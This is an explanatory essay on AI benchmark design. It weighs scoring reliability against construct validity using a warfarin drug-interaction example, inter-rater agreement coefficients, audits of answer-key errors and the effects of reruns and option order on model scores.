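# The trade-off between scoring reliability and construct validity in AI benchmark design

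## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for turning a model's responses into a score. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and report progress, and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability or an undesirable tendency. Most benchmarks are named after something broad, such as reasoning, medical knowledge or honesty. The designer has to decide what form the answers will take. A few lines of software can mark a million multiple-choice answers by the same rule, but someone has to read and judge a page of written advice.

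A common view is that benchmark designers face a trade-off: the more tightly they restrict the answer, the more consistent the scores become, and the less well they measure the capability in the benchmark's name. This view combines several claims, some about scorers, some about models and one about money, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

### One question in four forms

Suppose a woman of seventy takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a bladder infection. The antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so the warfarin's effect grows over the following days and she may bleed dangerously. Doctors usually choose a different antibiotic or, if they can't, test her clotting within a few days and adjust the warfarin dose.

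As a multiple-choice question, this might read: "What is the main danger of adding the antibiotic? (A) a blood clot, (B) bleeding, (C) kidney stones, (D) loss of hearing." The scorer only has to check whether the model's letter is B. But the model can choose B without understanding the interaction, because medical texts associate warfarin with bleeding whatever the other drug is. A better item writer would make the alternatives harder, for example by having all four concern the timing of the next blood test, and bad multiple-choice questions are a poor argument against multiple choice in general.

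Without the answer options, the model has to name the danger in a few words and come up with "bleeding" unaided. The scorer then has to decide whether other answers mean the same thing. "Haemorrhage" does, and "her INR will go too high" almost certainly does, since the INR is the standard blood measure for people on warfarin. Whether "toxicity" does is arguable.

If the model instead has to write advice to the doctor, the request need not reveal that there is a danger, so the model must work out what matters: the interaction, the alternative drug, the blood test and its timing, and the signs of bleeding the patient should watch for. This advice is much harder to score. One note might name the interaction correctly but recommend a blood test in two weeks, which is too late. Another might get the test and the day right but never explain why, and add a false remark about diet. Two experienced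 pharmacists could reasonably rank these notes in opposite orders, and a third could fail both.

In the conversation, the patient writes that she has new tablets for a bladder infection and asks whether to take them with food. She does not mention warfarin. The model has to ask what else she takes, notice the problem in her reply, explain it in words she can follow, and persuade her to call her doctor today. It must do this without frightening her into stopping the warfarin, which would put her at risk of the stroke it is meant to prevent. The scorer has to judge an exchange of perhaps a dozen messages. The patient's answers also depend on the model's questions, so if those questions change between runs, the repeated test is not exactly the same.

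*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses set notation to express the difference between choosing an answer and producing one. Let *Q* be the question, *R* the model's response and *A* the set of all correct responses to *Q*. When a model produces its own answer, scoring it means deciding whether *R* belongs to *A*. If *A* has only one member, comparing two strings of text is enough. Usually *A* has too many members to list, because people can say the same thing in many ways. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem by giving the model *Q* along with one correct answer *a* and several wrong ones, called distractors, and the response counts as correct only if *R* = *a*. This makes scoring trivial, but it also changes the task from generating a member of *A* to separating *a* from the distractors.

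The notation works well for the short answer. It works badly for the written advice, because a note is either in the set or out of it, yet one note can be better than another on timing and worse on explanation. It fits the conversation even less, which has no fixed *Q*.

### Reliability, accuracy and validity

A benchmark's construct is the capability or property it is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. For the warfarin question, the construct might be knowledge of drug interactions or the ability to advise patients safely. The response format is the form in which the model must give its answer. Multiple choice and short answers with one accepted meaning are constrained formats, while a free response may take any length and form. The scorer turns a response into a mark, and can be a person, a fixed rule in software or another language model.

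Reliability is the consistency of scores when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as the scorer or the occasion. Inter-rater reliability is high if two pharmacists give the same written advice the same mark, and keep doing so over many pieces of advice. The usual coefficients discount the agreement expected by chance. Test-retest reliability is high if the same model gets the same score when it takes the same test on Monday and again on Thursday. Its scores can differ because developers usually set language models to choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question in two different ways.

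Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They had models give short answers to word problems and counted exact matches with stored answers. Construct validity concerns the inference from that count to a claim about reasoning. It is therefore a property of how a score is interpreted, and one test's scores can be interpreted in several ways. The multiple-choice warfarin item, with decent distractors, might be fair evidence that a model has some pharmacological knowledge but poor evidence that it would advise a patient safely.

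A score can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. Suppose a program marks the short-answer version by exact match, which means comparing the response with a stored answer, and the stored answer is "bleeding". If a model answers "haemorrhage", the program gives it zero. It will do so every time, as will any other program that uses the same rule, so stability and agreement are perfect even though the mark is wrong. Accepting synonyms would fix this, and the mark would accurately record whether the model named the danger. It might still be a poor measure of whether the model gives safe advice, because the test still wouldn't cover a patient who never mentions her warfarin.

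### Kelly's reading test and its descendants

The case for constrained formats began more than a century ago with concerns about unreliable marking. In 1914, Frederick J. Kelly, an American educationist, wrote a dissertation on how much teachers' marks varied. According to Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, Kelly complained that marks depended too heavily on the individual teacher's judgement and that marking took too much time. To address both problems, he proposed questions with one indisputable answer.

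Kelly published the Kansas Silent Reading Test in 1915. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, reprint two of its items as among the first multiple-choice questions. In one, the child has to think of the peel of apples and oranges and draw a line around the name of the fruit with the thinner peel. Another of Kelly's items, which Davidson quotes, lists a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf and has the child draw a line around the animal that is useful on a farm. Under Kelly's instructions, a child who drew the line under "cow" instead of around it scored zero, and every teacher would have given the same score. Whether zero was the right mark depends on the construct being measured, since following a written instruction may well be part of reading but has no bearing on what a child knows about animals.

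According to Davidson, many educators objected that the test measured only lower-order thinking. They defended the essay because it showed how a pupil connected and organised ideas. Kelly's complaint was about reliability and theirs was about validity, so the dispute already involved both sides of the modern trade-off.

The need to test large numbers of people favoured Kelly's approach. During the First World War, psychologists working for the US Army had to test recruits in groups, and most parts of the Army Alpha, their test for men who could read, used multiple choice. The programme had examined 1,726,966 men by the end of the war, according to a figure cited by Clauser and colleagues. Machines then took over the marking. Hack Education (2015) traces IBM's 805 Test Scoring Machine, on sale from 1937, to a physics teacher's device that detected pencil marks on paper and compared them with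 an answer key.

Popular accounts often add that Kelly turned against his invention. According to Veritas Journal, he came to regret the impact of standardised testing and lost the presidency of the University of Idaho for resisting it. The evidence for this is thin. When he left, TIME reported that he had resigned in a quarrel over money, after the State Board of Education refused a budget that raised faculty salaries at the expense of other spending. Digressio's *STEM and the Liberal Arts* (2019) reprints remarks from 1928 in which he calls college "a place to learn how to educate oneself", which is consistent with doubts about drilling facts but does not concern tests. He may have had such doubts, but the argument about formats doesn't depend on whether he did.

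The people who test language models adopted multiple choice for much the same reasons as Kelly. Chandak and colleagues observe that human experts are too slow and expensive to read every response from every new model. Software can mark a choice quickly and objectively. Scoring by rule extends well beyond multiple choice. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used exact match for at least part of the scoring.

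### The argument in four premises

Stated as an argument, the trade-off runs as follows.

1. Constrained formats raise agreement between scorers.
2. Constrained formats raise stability when the same model takes the test again.
3. Constrained formats capture less of the construct than free responses do.
4. No affordable design gives both high reliability and high construct validity.

Conclusion: a benchmark designer has to give up some reliability or some construct validity.

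All four are empirical claims, and each could turn out to be false, or true only for some constructs.

Premise 1 would fail if scorers of free responses, given suitable training or good written criteria, agreed about as well as scorers of constrained answers. It could also weaken if constrained answers were scored less consistently than expected. A model told to reply with a letter may write three paragraphs that mention both B and C, and two programs can extract different letters from them. Bean and colleagues advise designers to check such extraction for accuracy and consistency, which suggests that the scoring of constrained answers is not automatically reliable.

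A fixed rule guarantees that the same letter always gets the same mark, but not that the model will give the same letter. Premise 2 would therefore be false if scores on multiple-choice questions varied as much as scores on free responses when someone reran the test, reworded the questions or shuffled the options. This is a real possibility, because Chandak and colleagues note in passing that multiple-choice results can be sensitive to the order of the options.

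Ballan and Wiliam (*In Defense of Multiple Choice*, 2018) point out that a student exam with only a few essays covers few topics, so a student who happens to know those topics does well by luck. Over a hundred short questions, the luck mostly evens out. They hold that luck in the choice of topics usually causes much more error than marking essays by hand. They separate this effect of test length from the choice between multiple-choice and written answers, since a hundred short answers in the student's own words would sample the subject just as widely. Some of the reliability credited to multiple choice may therefore come from asking many questions.

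Premise 3 has no clear meaning until someone names the construct. If the construct is the ability to recognise a dangerous pair of drugs on a list, a multiple-choice test may lose almost nothing. If it is the ability to give patients safe advice, the loss looks large, but that would need to be tested. Refuting the premise would require showing that scores in the constrained format predict a criterion outside the test, such as pharmacists' verdicts on how models handled real patients, as accurately as free-response scores do. Similar average scores in the two formats would not be enough, since two tests can have the same average and rank the models differently.

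Ballan and Wiliam reject the general form of premise 3. They believe that short questions can test higher-order thinking, though they concede that such questions are harder to write. In their example, from a law school, a plaintiff suing for defamation wants to add a claim for damage to her car, which the defendant backed into after a deposition. Each of the four options gives a ruling and a reason. To choose one, a student has to weigh separate doctrines about which claims a federal court may hear together, so remembering one fact is not enough. This example and their classroom experience give good grounds for doubting that constrained formats must be shallow. But Ballan and Wiliam do not compare students' scores across formats, so they cannot estimate how much depth such formats usually lose.

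Premise 4 would be false if even one affordable benchmark design did well on both scoring reliability and construct validity. Chandak and colleagues propose a method that might qualify, called answer matching. The model answers without seeing any options, and a second language model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. On the knowledge questions they studied, recent models used as matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and the method cost no more than multiple choice. They also say that it would have done much worse two years earlier, so premise 4 may have been true when designers settled on their formats and have become false since. However, answer matching needs a reference answer, which the short-answer version of the warfarin question has but the conversation with the patient lacks. The premise could therefore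 be false for knowledge of drug interactions and still be true for safe advice.

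## Agreement between scorers

Premise 1, that constrained formats raise agreement between scorers, seems obvious, since two people can hardly disagree about whether a letter is B. The size of the advantage depends on how well scorers agree about free responses. The simplest measure of that agreement, the percentage of responses that both scorers mark the same, can mislead badly.

### Measuring agreement

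Suppose two pharmacists read the same 100 notes of advice about the woman on warfarin, mark each one pass or fail, and agree on 86 of them. How much this raw agreement of 86% means depends on how many notes each pharmacist passes. If each passes 90, two people marking at random at that rate would both pass 81% of the notes and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%, and the pharmacists' agreement is only four points higher. If each passes 50, random marking would give 50% agreement, and 86% is a large improvement.

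Cohen's kappa puts the improvement on a scale. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Kappa is 0 when scorers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two pharmacists each mark the same 100 notes and agree on 86, kappa depends on how many notes they pass. With 90 passes each, it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. With 50 passes each, it is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.72. In the case with 90 passes, both pharmacists pass the same 83 notes, but anyone using their marks to find dangerous advice would get two lists of ten failed notes with only three in common.

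Kappa depends on the pass rate as well as the scorers' skill, so a low kappa does not prove that the scorers are careless. Suppose two pharmacists each give the wrong mark to about 7.6% of notes, at random and independently of each other. They will agree on 86% of notes, whatever share of the notes deserves to pass. Kappa will be 0.72 if half the notes deserve to pass, but only about 0.23 if 97% do, because bad notes are then so rare that most of the fails are mistakes. Kappas from two benchmarks with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, which makes it harder to use them to compare response formats.

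Other coefficients suit other designs. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each scorer's own pass rate, while Scott's pi pools the two rates and so does not account for one scorer being more lenient. If one pharmacist passes 90 notes, the other passes 76, and they still agree on 86, kappa is 0.52 and pi is 0.50. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing marks and any number of scorers, and it can give large disagreements more weight than small ones.

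Ordinary kappa counts only exact matches as agreement, which matters for marks out of five. Suppose one pharmacist gives four notes 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Kappa is negative (−0.23) because the two never agree exactly, although they rank the notes identically. The intraclass correlation treats the marks as numbers and measures the share of their total variance that comes from real differences between the notes. Here it is 0.77 in the form that counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, and 1 in the form that ignores strictness.

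Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, matches coefficients to rating designs along the following lines (Scott's pi is an addition).

| Coefficient | Scorers | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any two | Labels, with no correction for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two for every response | Unordered labels |
| Scott's pi | Two, treated as interchangeable | Unordered labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, the same number for each response | Unordered labels |
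| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps allowed | Labels, ranks or numbers |
| Intraclass correlation | The same scorers for every response | Numbers |

Klaus Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. These thresholds are conventions and are not derived mathematically.

### Exact match has no second scorer

All of these coefficients compare scorers who could have disagreed. Software that compares a model's letter with a stored letter applies a single rule, so a second copy of the program would give the same scores. Caban argues that inter-rater reliability is undefined in this case, and he is right, because perfect agreement is not evidence of reliability when no other result was possible. An agreement coefficient also could not reveal that a rule wrongly rejects "haemorrhage", since every copy of the program would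 reject it.

He also cites a preprint by Gurram on language models that use tools. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835, while a rule that searched the outputs for fixed strings reached only 0.049 against each of them. This is one study of one scoring rule, but it shows that human scorers can agree closely on free responses.

Under exact-match scoring, the person who wrote the answer key is the scorer whose reliability matters. The natural way to measure it is to have a second expert answer the questions without seeing the key. WebArena Verified, a corrected set of tasks for models that operate websites, used a similar check. A second annotator relabelled the tasks without seeing the first labels, and the two sets agreed at a kappa of 0.83. The labels recorded each task's category and whether it was ambiguous, so the kappa does not measure how reliably anyone can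 judge success on the tasks. Most of the evidence on answer keys comes from audits after release, once models had started to fail suspicious questions.

### Errors in answer keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 very hard academic questions, all multiple choice or short answer so that software could grade them. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the verdict on the other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's expert reviewers had spent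 only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

The exam's makers then checked a health-focused subset themselves and estimated the rate of disagreement at 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. An answer key's error rate therefore depends on how much experts agree and how many must object before an answer counts as wrong.

The exam's physics questions appear to have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of them, in which 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question on metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The key is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets zero. Two competent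 physicists could easily have written different keys for this question, so under exact-match scoring, a model's score can depend on which of them wrote the key.

In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and language models to check every question in the exam. They passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided because they lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them. They checked each question's wording and worked solution as well as its answer, and 10 of their 19 categories of defect concern the solution, which exact-match scoring does not use. The 73% of questions that were revised or left undecided therefore do not necessarily all have wrong answers.

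Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original statement or answer was faulty. Some of that gain may come from how the team found the faults. They had leading models attempt each question up to eight times and treated strong disagreement with the answer key as a sign of a possible fault, so their corrections may favour answers that models already give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

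Specialists wrote the exam, but the way its questions were selected raised the share with errors. Its makers kept questions that the leading models of the time failed, and a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the screening models can answer 80% of the other 950. The models will fail nearly all of the 50 and 190 of the others. About 240 questions survive, and 21% of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of those submitted.

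The same thing happens with image benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of pictures that image-recognition models tend to get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human labelling that about 36% of its labels are wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) finds that errors from ImageNet, a large photo collection, are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in benchmarks derived from it as in ImageNet itself. The high figures for Humanity's Last Exam are therefore a poor guide to constrained formats in general.

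Tests that nobody filtered for difficulty in this way seem to contain fewer errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. Reviewers consulted the exam materials for every question that at most one model answered correctly, and confirmed two errors, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. This method would miss an error in the answer key if most models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

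Most benchmarks lack a second answer key, but MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, has something close to one because more than one team has corrected it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares two re-labellings of its high-school mathematics questions. One is from MMLU-Redux, for which 14 experts checked part of the benchmark. The two agreed on 99 of the 100 questions they shared. On the remaining question, an MMLU-Redux expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

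Even a short numerical reference answer can be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an automated audit of MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, in which language models flagged 279 of 1,047 reference answers (26.6%) as likely errors. In one case, the reference answer seems to come from confusing haemoglobin with albumin. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven of their reviews, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 60%.

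All audits that start from disagreements between models and the answer key also leave a benchmark's overall error rate unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges this limit for a benchmark on long documents. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but was marked wrong on. Searching these questions is efficient because errors are concentrated there, but nobody has checked a random sample.

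A fixed key still has a practical advantage. Once someone finds an error in it, they can correct it and mark every stored response again in seconds, whereas a pharmacist who has misjudged the timing of a blood test has to reread the notes. But constrained formats guarantee agreement only because every scorer applies the same key-writer's decision. A fair test of premise 1 would compare the agreement between two experts marking free responses with the agreement between two experts writing keys. For hard questions at the edge of a field, the key-writers may not agree much more often than the markers.

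### How often evaluators check

Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on agentic evaluation, which tests models on multi-step tasks that often involve tools. His main result is that 26 of them report no chance-corrected statistic for agreement between scorers. His table lists five more that give only raw agreement, which would bring the count to 31. He also found that 11 papers used a coefficient that did not suit the rating design. One of these, AgentProcessBench, is better known for its raw agreement of 89.1% than for its kappa of 0.767, which treats a three-point scale as unordered labels.

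Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. Five of the papers contain no ratings of their own, so they had no agreement to report. Several others use a single deterministic rule. SWE-bench, for example, runs software tests on a model's code. By Caban's own argument, an agreement coefficient would be undefined for these papers. They instead lack a comparison between the rule's results and human judgment.

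The four coders in Caban's survey were Caban himself and three language models. He reports that between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence for their codes do not appear in the papers. He also reports agreement separately for each question. The four coders reached an alpha of 0.834 on which coefficient a paper reports, but 0.536 on whether that coefficient suited the design. The first answer was printed in the paper, while the second required judgement.

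This suggests that premise 1 conflates the form of an answer with how settled the question is. Scorers can agree closely about free text if they are looking for something definite in it, as Gurram's annotators did. Multiple choice looks much more reliable than free text when the question calls for judgement.

Caban also proposes that errors multiply, so that a benchmark's total validity is at most *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃, where the factors are the quality of the tasks, any simulated users and the scoring. A test that kept 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal at the three stages would retain at most 42%. He calls this a heuristic and a conceptual bound, not a theorem. It assumes that the three kinds of failure are independent. He could not compute the total for any of the benchmarks he applied it to, because none had a usable value for scoring. His warning that errors accumulate is sensible, but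 the formula is not evidence that they do so at this rate.

### The case for multiple choice in PRISMM-Bench

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, give one of the more explicit arguments for choosing multiple choice for its reliability. They collected 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers had spotted in machine-learning papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text, and asked models to pick the right description of each from four options. They accept that open-ended answers are closer to real use. To justify their choice, they had eight models write their own descriptions of the inconsistencies for a subset of the questions. Three language models then rated from 1 to 5 how well each description matched the known problem, once with the relevant part of the paper and once without it.

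Selch and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is more reproducible than the open-ended version, to which they raise three objections. The judges gave different scores and rankings to the same outputs, and some models moved two or three places depending on the judge. GPT-5 could not run with its randomness turned off, so it might score the same answer differently another time. Judges also tended to favour models from their own family.

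Their own table supports this less strongly than they suggest. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of *n* models through the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For the ranks that the judges gave without seeing the paper, the Spearman correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 is about 0.93. Seven of the eight models differ by at most one place between the two rankings and the other differs by two, so the squared differences add up to only 6. For Gemini and the third judge, GLM 4.5V, the sum is 34 and the correlation is about 0.60. All of the three-place shifts in the table involve GLM, which Selch and colleagues describe as particularly unstable.

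| Pair of judges | Without the paper | With the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5V | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 and GLM 4.5V | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Many of the shifts also come from near-ties. When GPT-5 judges without the paper, the models it ranks fourth, fifth and sixth are only 0.03 points apart on the five-point scale, so a slightly different sample of questions could reorder them. The correlations are also rough because they are based on only eight models. The table is stronger evidence that one judge, GLM, was weak than that open-ended scoring fails, and a designer could reasonably have dropped GLM.

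The evidence of family bias is mixed. Gemini and GPT-5 each ranked themselves first when they could see the paper, but without it Gemini ranked GPT-5 above itself. The objection about randomness is fair, though Selch and colleagues do not report how much GPT-5's scores changed when it scored the same answers again.

Multiple choice also had a problem in this benchmark, even though any two scorers would have agreed completely on the marks. When the options were ordinary sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with 25% for guessing. Selch and colleagues reduced this to 34.0% by rewriting the options in a rigid structured form.

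### Disagreement that is not error

When scorers disagree about harm or quality, often neither is wrong. Raters may differ over whether a joke is toxic because they understand "toxic" differently, or because the joke has a different meaning where they live. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two causes of disagreement, and more careful reading helps with neither. An instruction may be ambiguous because it gives too little context to tell what the speaker meant, or a concept such as "stereotype" may be too vague to settle the case.

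In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine the effect of asking raters for a single label when more than one may be reasonable. They compare forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with a response set, where the rater marks every option they find reasonable. A yes-or-no question about toxicity has three possible response sets: yes, no, and both.

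In one model of rating, the observed labels are the product of three things, *O* = *F*(*E*θ). Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they were careful, *E* describes their lapses of attention, and *F* describes how raters with more than one acceptable answer pick one. Only θ reflects what raters think of the item, but an agreement coefficient calculated from forced choices mixes all three.

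Of 100 careful raters who read a comment, 40 might find it toxic, 20 might find it harmless, and 40 might think either answer is reasonable. If the undecided raters all choose "toxic", the vote is 80 to 20 for toxic, but if they all choose "harmless", it is 60 to 40 for harmless. A majority vote can therefore turn the same opinions into opposite "gold labels", the labels that evaluators treat as correct.

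Agreement changes too. Two raters chosen at random would give the same response set 36% of the time. If everyone has to choose and the undecided toss a coin, they agree 52% of the time. If the instructions add "when in doubt, mark it toxic", they agree 68% of the time. The raters' opinions of the comment are the same in all three cases. Raw agreement rises only because the forced choice hides that forty people found the comment borderline. A chance-corrected coefficient over many comments would not necessarily rise in the same way. If the test is supposed to measure how harmful people find a model's output, those borderline judgments are part of the construct.

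Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models judge toxicity in online comments, then compared methods for choosing the best judge. The usual forced-choice method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several acceptable answers. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the test to 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a largest loss of 31%. Under forced choice, a judge's score can depend on whether it breaks ties as the human raters did, even when it recognizes the same ambiguity.

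Larger and more varied panels preserve more of this information. Among the papers without an agreement statistic, Caban counts a study of conversational safety by Movva, Koh and Pierson that used ratings from 112 demographically diverse annotators. A coefficient would have been useful, but a single value for the whole panel could result either from random inconsistency or from two groups of raters who consistently disagree about which conversations are safe. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know which it was.

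Designers can also raise agreement by breaking a judgement into smaller ones. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026), a benchmark on designing language lessons, replaced rating scales with pass-or-fail criteria to make human reviewers and language-model judges easier to calibrate. Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and +10. A similar rubric for the warfarin note might include criteria for whether it names the interaction and whether it puts the blood test early enough. Two pharmacists would probably agree on both. They might still disagree about how much a missing explanation should lower the score, but the rubric's designers decide that in advance when they set the weights.

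As with an answer key, the designer has made one decision that replaces many by the scorers. Edgell and colleagues had 221 practitioners rate the adequacy of the criteria, and the average was 4.18 out of 5. That is good evidence that the criteria are sensible, but it does not show that the practitioners would have chosen the same weights.

In the hardest case in these sources, a mental health study by Jafari and colleagues that Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' responses. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and alpha was −0.203, which is less agreement than chance would produce. Caban concludes that nobody has specified the construct well enough to measure it reliably. The psychiatrists may instead hold different but defensible views about what makes a reply to a distressed person safe.

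Having the three psychiatrists rate the same responses again a few weeks later, without seeing the earlier marks, would help show whether they disagree because the rubric is unclear or because their judgments differ. If their own marks change between rounds, the rubric needs work. If each psychiatrist gives the same marks again but still disagrees with the other two, a benchmark with one correct answer per question would only measure agreement with whichever psychiatrist wrote the key.

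## Stability of a score when the test is repeated

Premise 2 is that constrained formats make scores more stable when the same model takes the test again. Suppose a model picks B, bleeding, for the multiple-choice warfarin question. On a second run it might pick another letter by chance, or because someone changed "main danger" to "chief risk" or moved "bleeding" from B to D. Its total score would change if the test drew a different hundred drug pairs, or if a different program or pharmacist marked the answers. The company that hosts the model may also have updated it between runs without changing its name, so the second run may measure a different model.

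When a test is repeated, a fixed scoring rule removes only the variation in scores that comes from the scorer. Multiple-choice questions add another source of variation, the order of the options. The software around a model may also affect the score. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that scores from a developer interface hold for the chatbot the public uses.

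### A person's retest and a model's

To measure the retest reliability of a test for people, testers usually give a group the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a review of how the US military measured job performance, notes that one repetition is often possible but many are usually impossible. People remember the questions, get tired, and may learn something between sessions.

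If a model keeps nothing from earlier runs, an evaluator can ask it the same question about warfarin a thousand times and count how often it answers "bleeding". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that nobody can do this with people, who cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts.

Retesting a person shows whether performance holds up from one day to another, whereas retesting a model mostly shows how much chance affects its choice of words, because its ability cannot change unless someone retrains it. Evaluators can suppress that chance by fixing the random seed or by making the model always choose the most likely word. The score will then repeat almost exactly in any format, but it may still depend on incidental details of wording. Wang calls these remedies brittle because they work only for exactly the same model.

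Identical results across repeated runs can also be an artefact of the test setup. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to score the same responses several times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical character for character, because an intermediate server was sending stored copies of earlier replies.

Even with human test takers, scores look more reliable when the retest repeats the same tasks. According to the National Research Council, the Marine Corps found a retest coefficient of about 0.90 for a hands-on test of infantry skills, but only 0.78 between two versions with different tasks.

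### The standard error of a score

The standard error of a benchmark score allows for the luck of which questions the test happens to contain. If a model answers a share *p* of *N* questions correctly, then

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.25 / 164), or about 4 percentage points. The model would score within 8 points of its long-run average on about 95% of comparable 164-problem sets. Two models that took different sets would have to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level, because both scores contain error.

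Wang divides the error in a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. For example, one model might always get the same 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while another guesses at random each time. Both scores have a standard error of 5 points. If the test is repeated with the same questions, the consistent model will score exactly 50 again, while the guessing model might score 43 or 58. The consistent model would therefore look perfectly reliable, although a new set of 100 questions could easily move its score by 5 points.

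Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. On HumanEval, the gap between two models' scores needed for significance falls from 11 points to 8 if both models take the same problems, and to between 2 and 4 if the evaluator also averages many runs. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger part of the error when models were compared on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise.

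Software scores both of these benchmarks by rule, so these figures include no disagreement between scorers. Variation in the models' output alone is enough to hide a difference of several points.

### Option order and prompt format

Most research on the stability of multiple-choice scores concerns the order of the options. Early work from 2023 and 2024 found that language models favoured certain positions, partly because of the labels A, B, C and D. Shuffling the options now often leaves the average scores of strong models nearly unchanged. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a test of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school entrance exam. Shuffling changed the results of leading models on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions and those of small models on 25% to 30%. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so no model's average moved much.

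That stability is good enough for a leaderboard. But if a quarter of a small model's results depend on the run or the order, it is less reassuring to a developer who wants to know whether the model can handle one particular drug interaction.

Some of those results might have changed without any shuffling. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, found that on one small set of questions, reordering the options changed Grok 4's score more than rerunning the questions in the same order did.

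Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, made 26 versions of each of 1,273 medical questions by shuffling the options, removing some, or replacing a wrong one with "none of the above". GPT-4o got 85% of the original questions right, but got every version right for only 73% of them. MedLlama3, a small medical model, fell from 74% to 18%.

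Requiring a model to answer all 26 versions of a question correctly is harsh, because a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each version would fail 23% of the questions. Average scores are fairer. Across the ten versions that had five options, like the originals, GPT-4o averaged 86% and MedLlama3 62%. GPT-4o's score was therefore stable, while MedLlama3's original 74% overstated its accuracy by 12 points.

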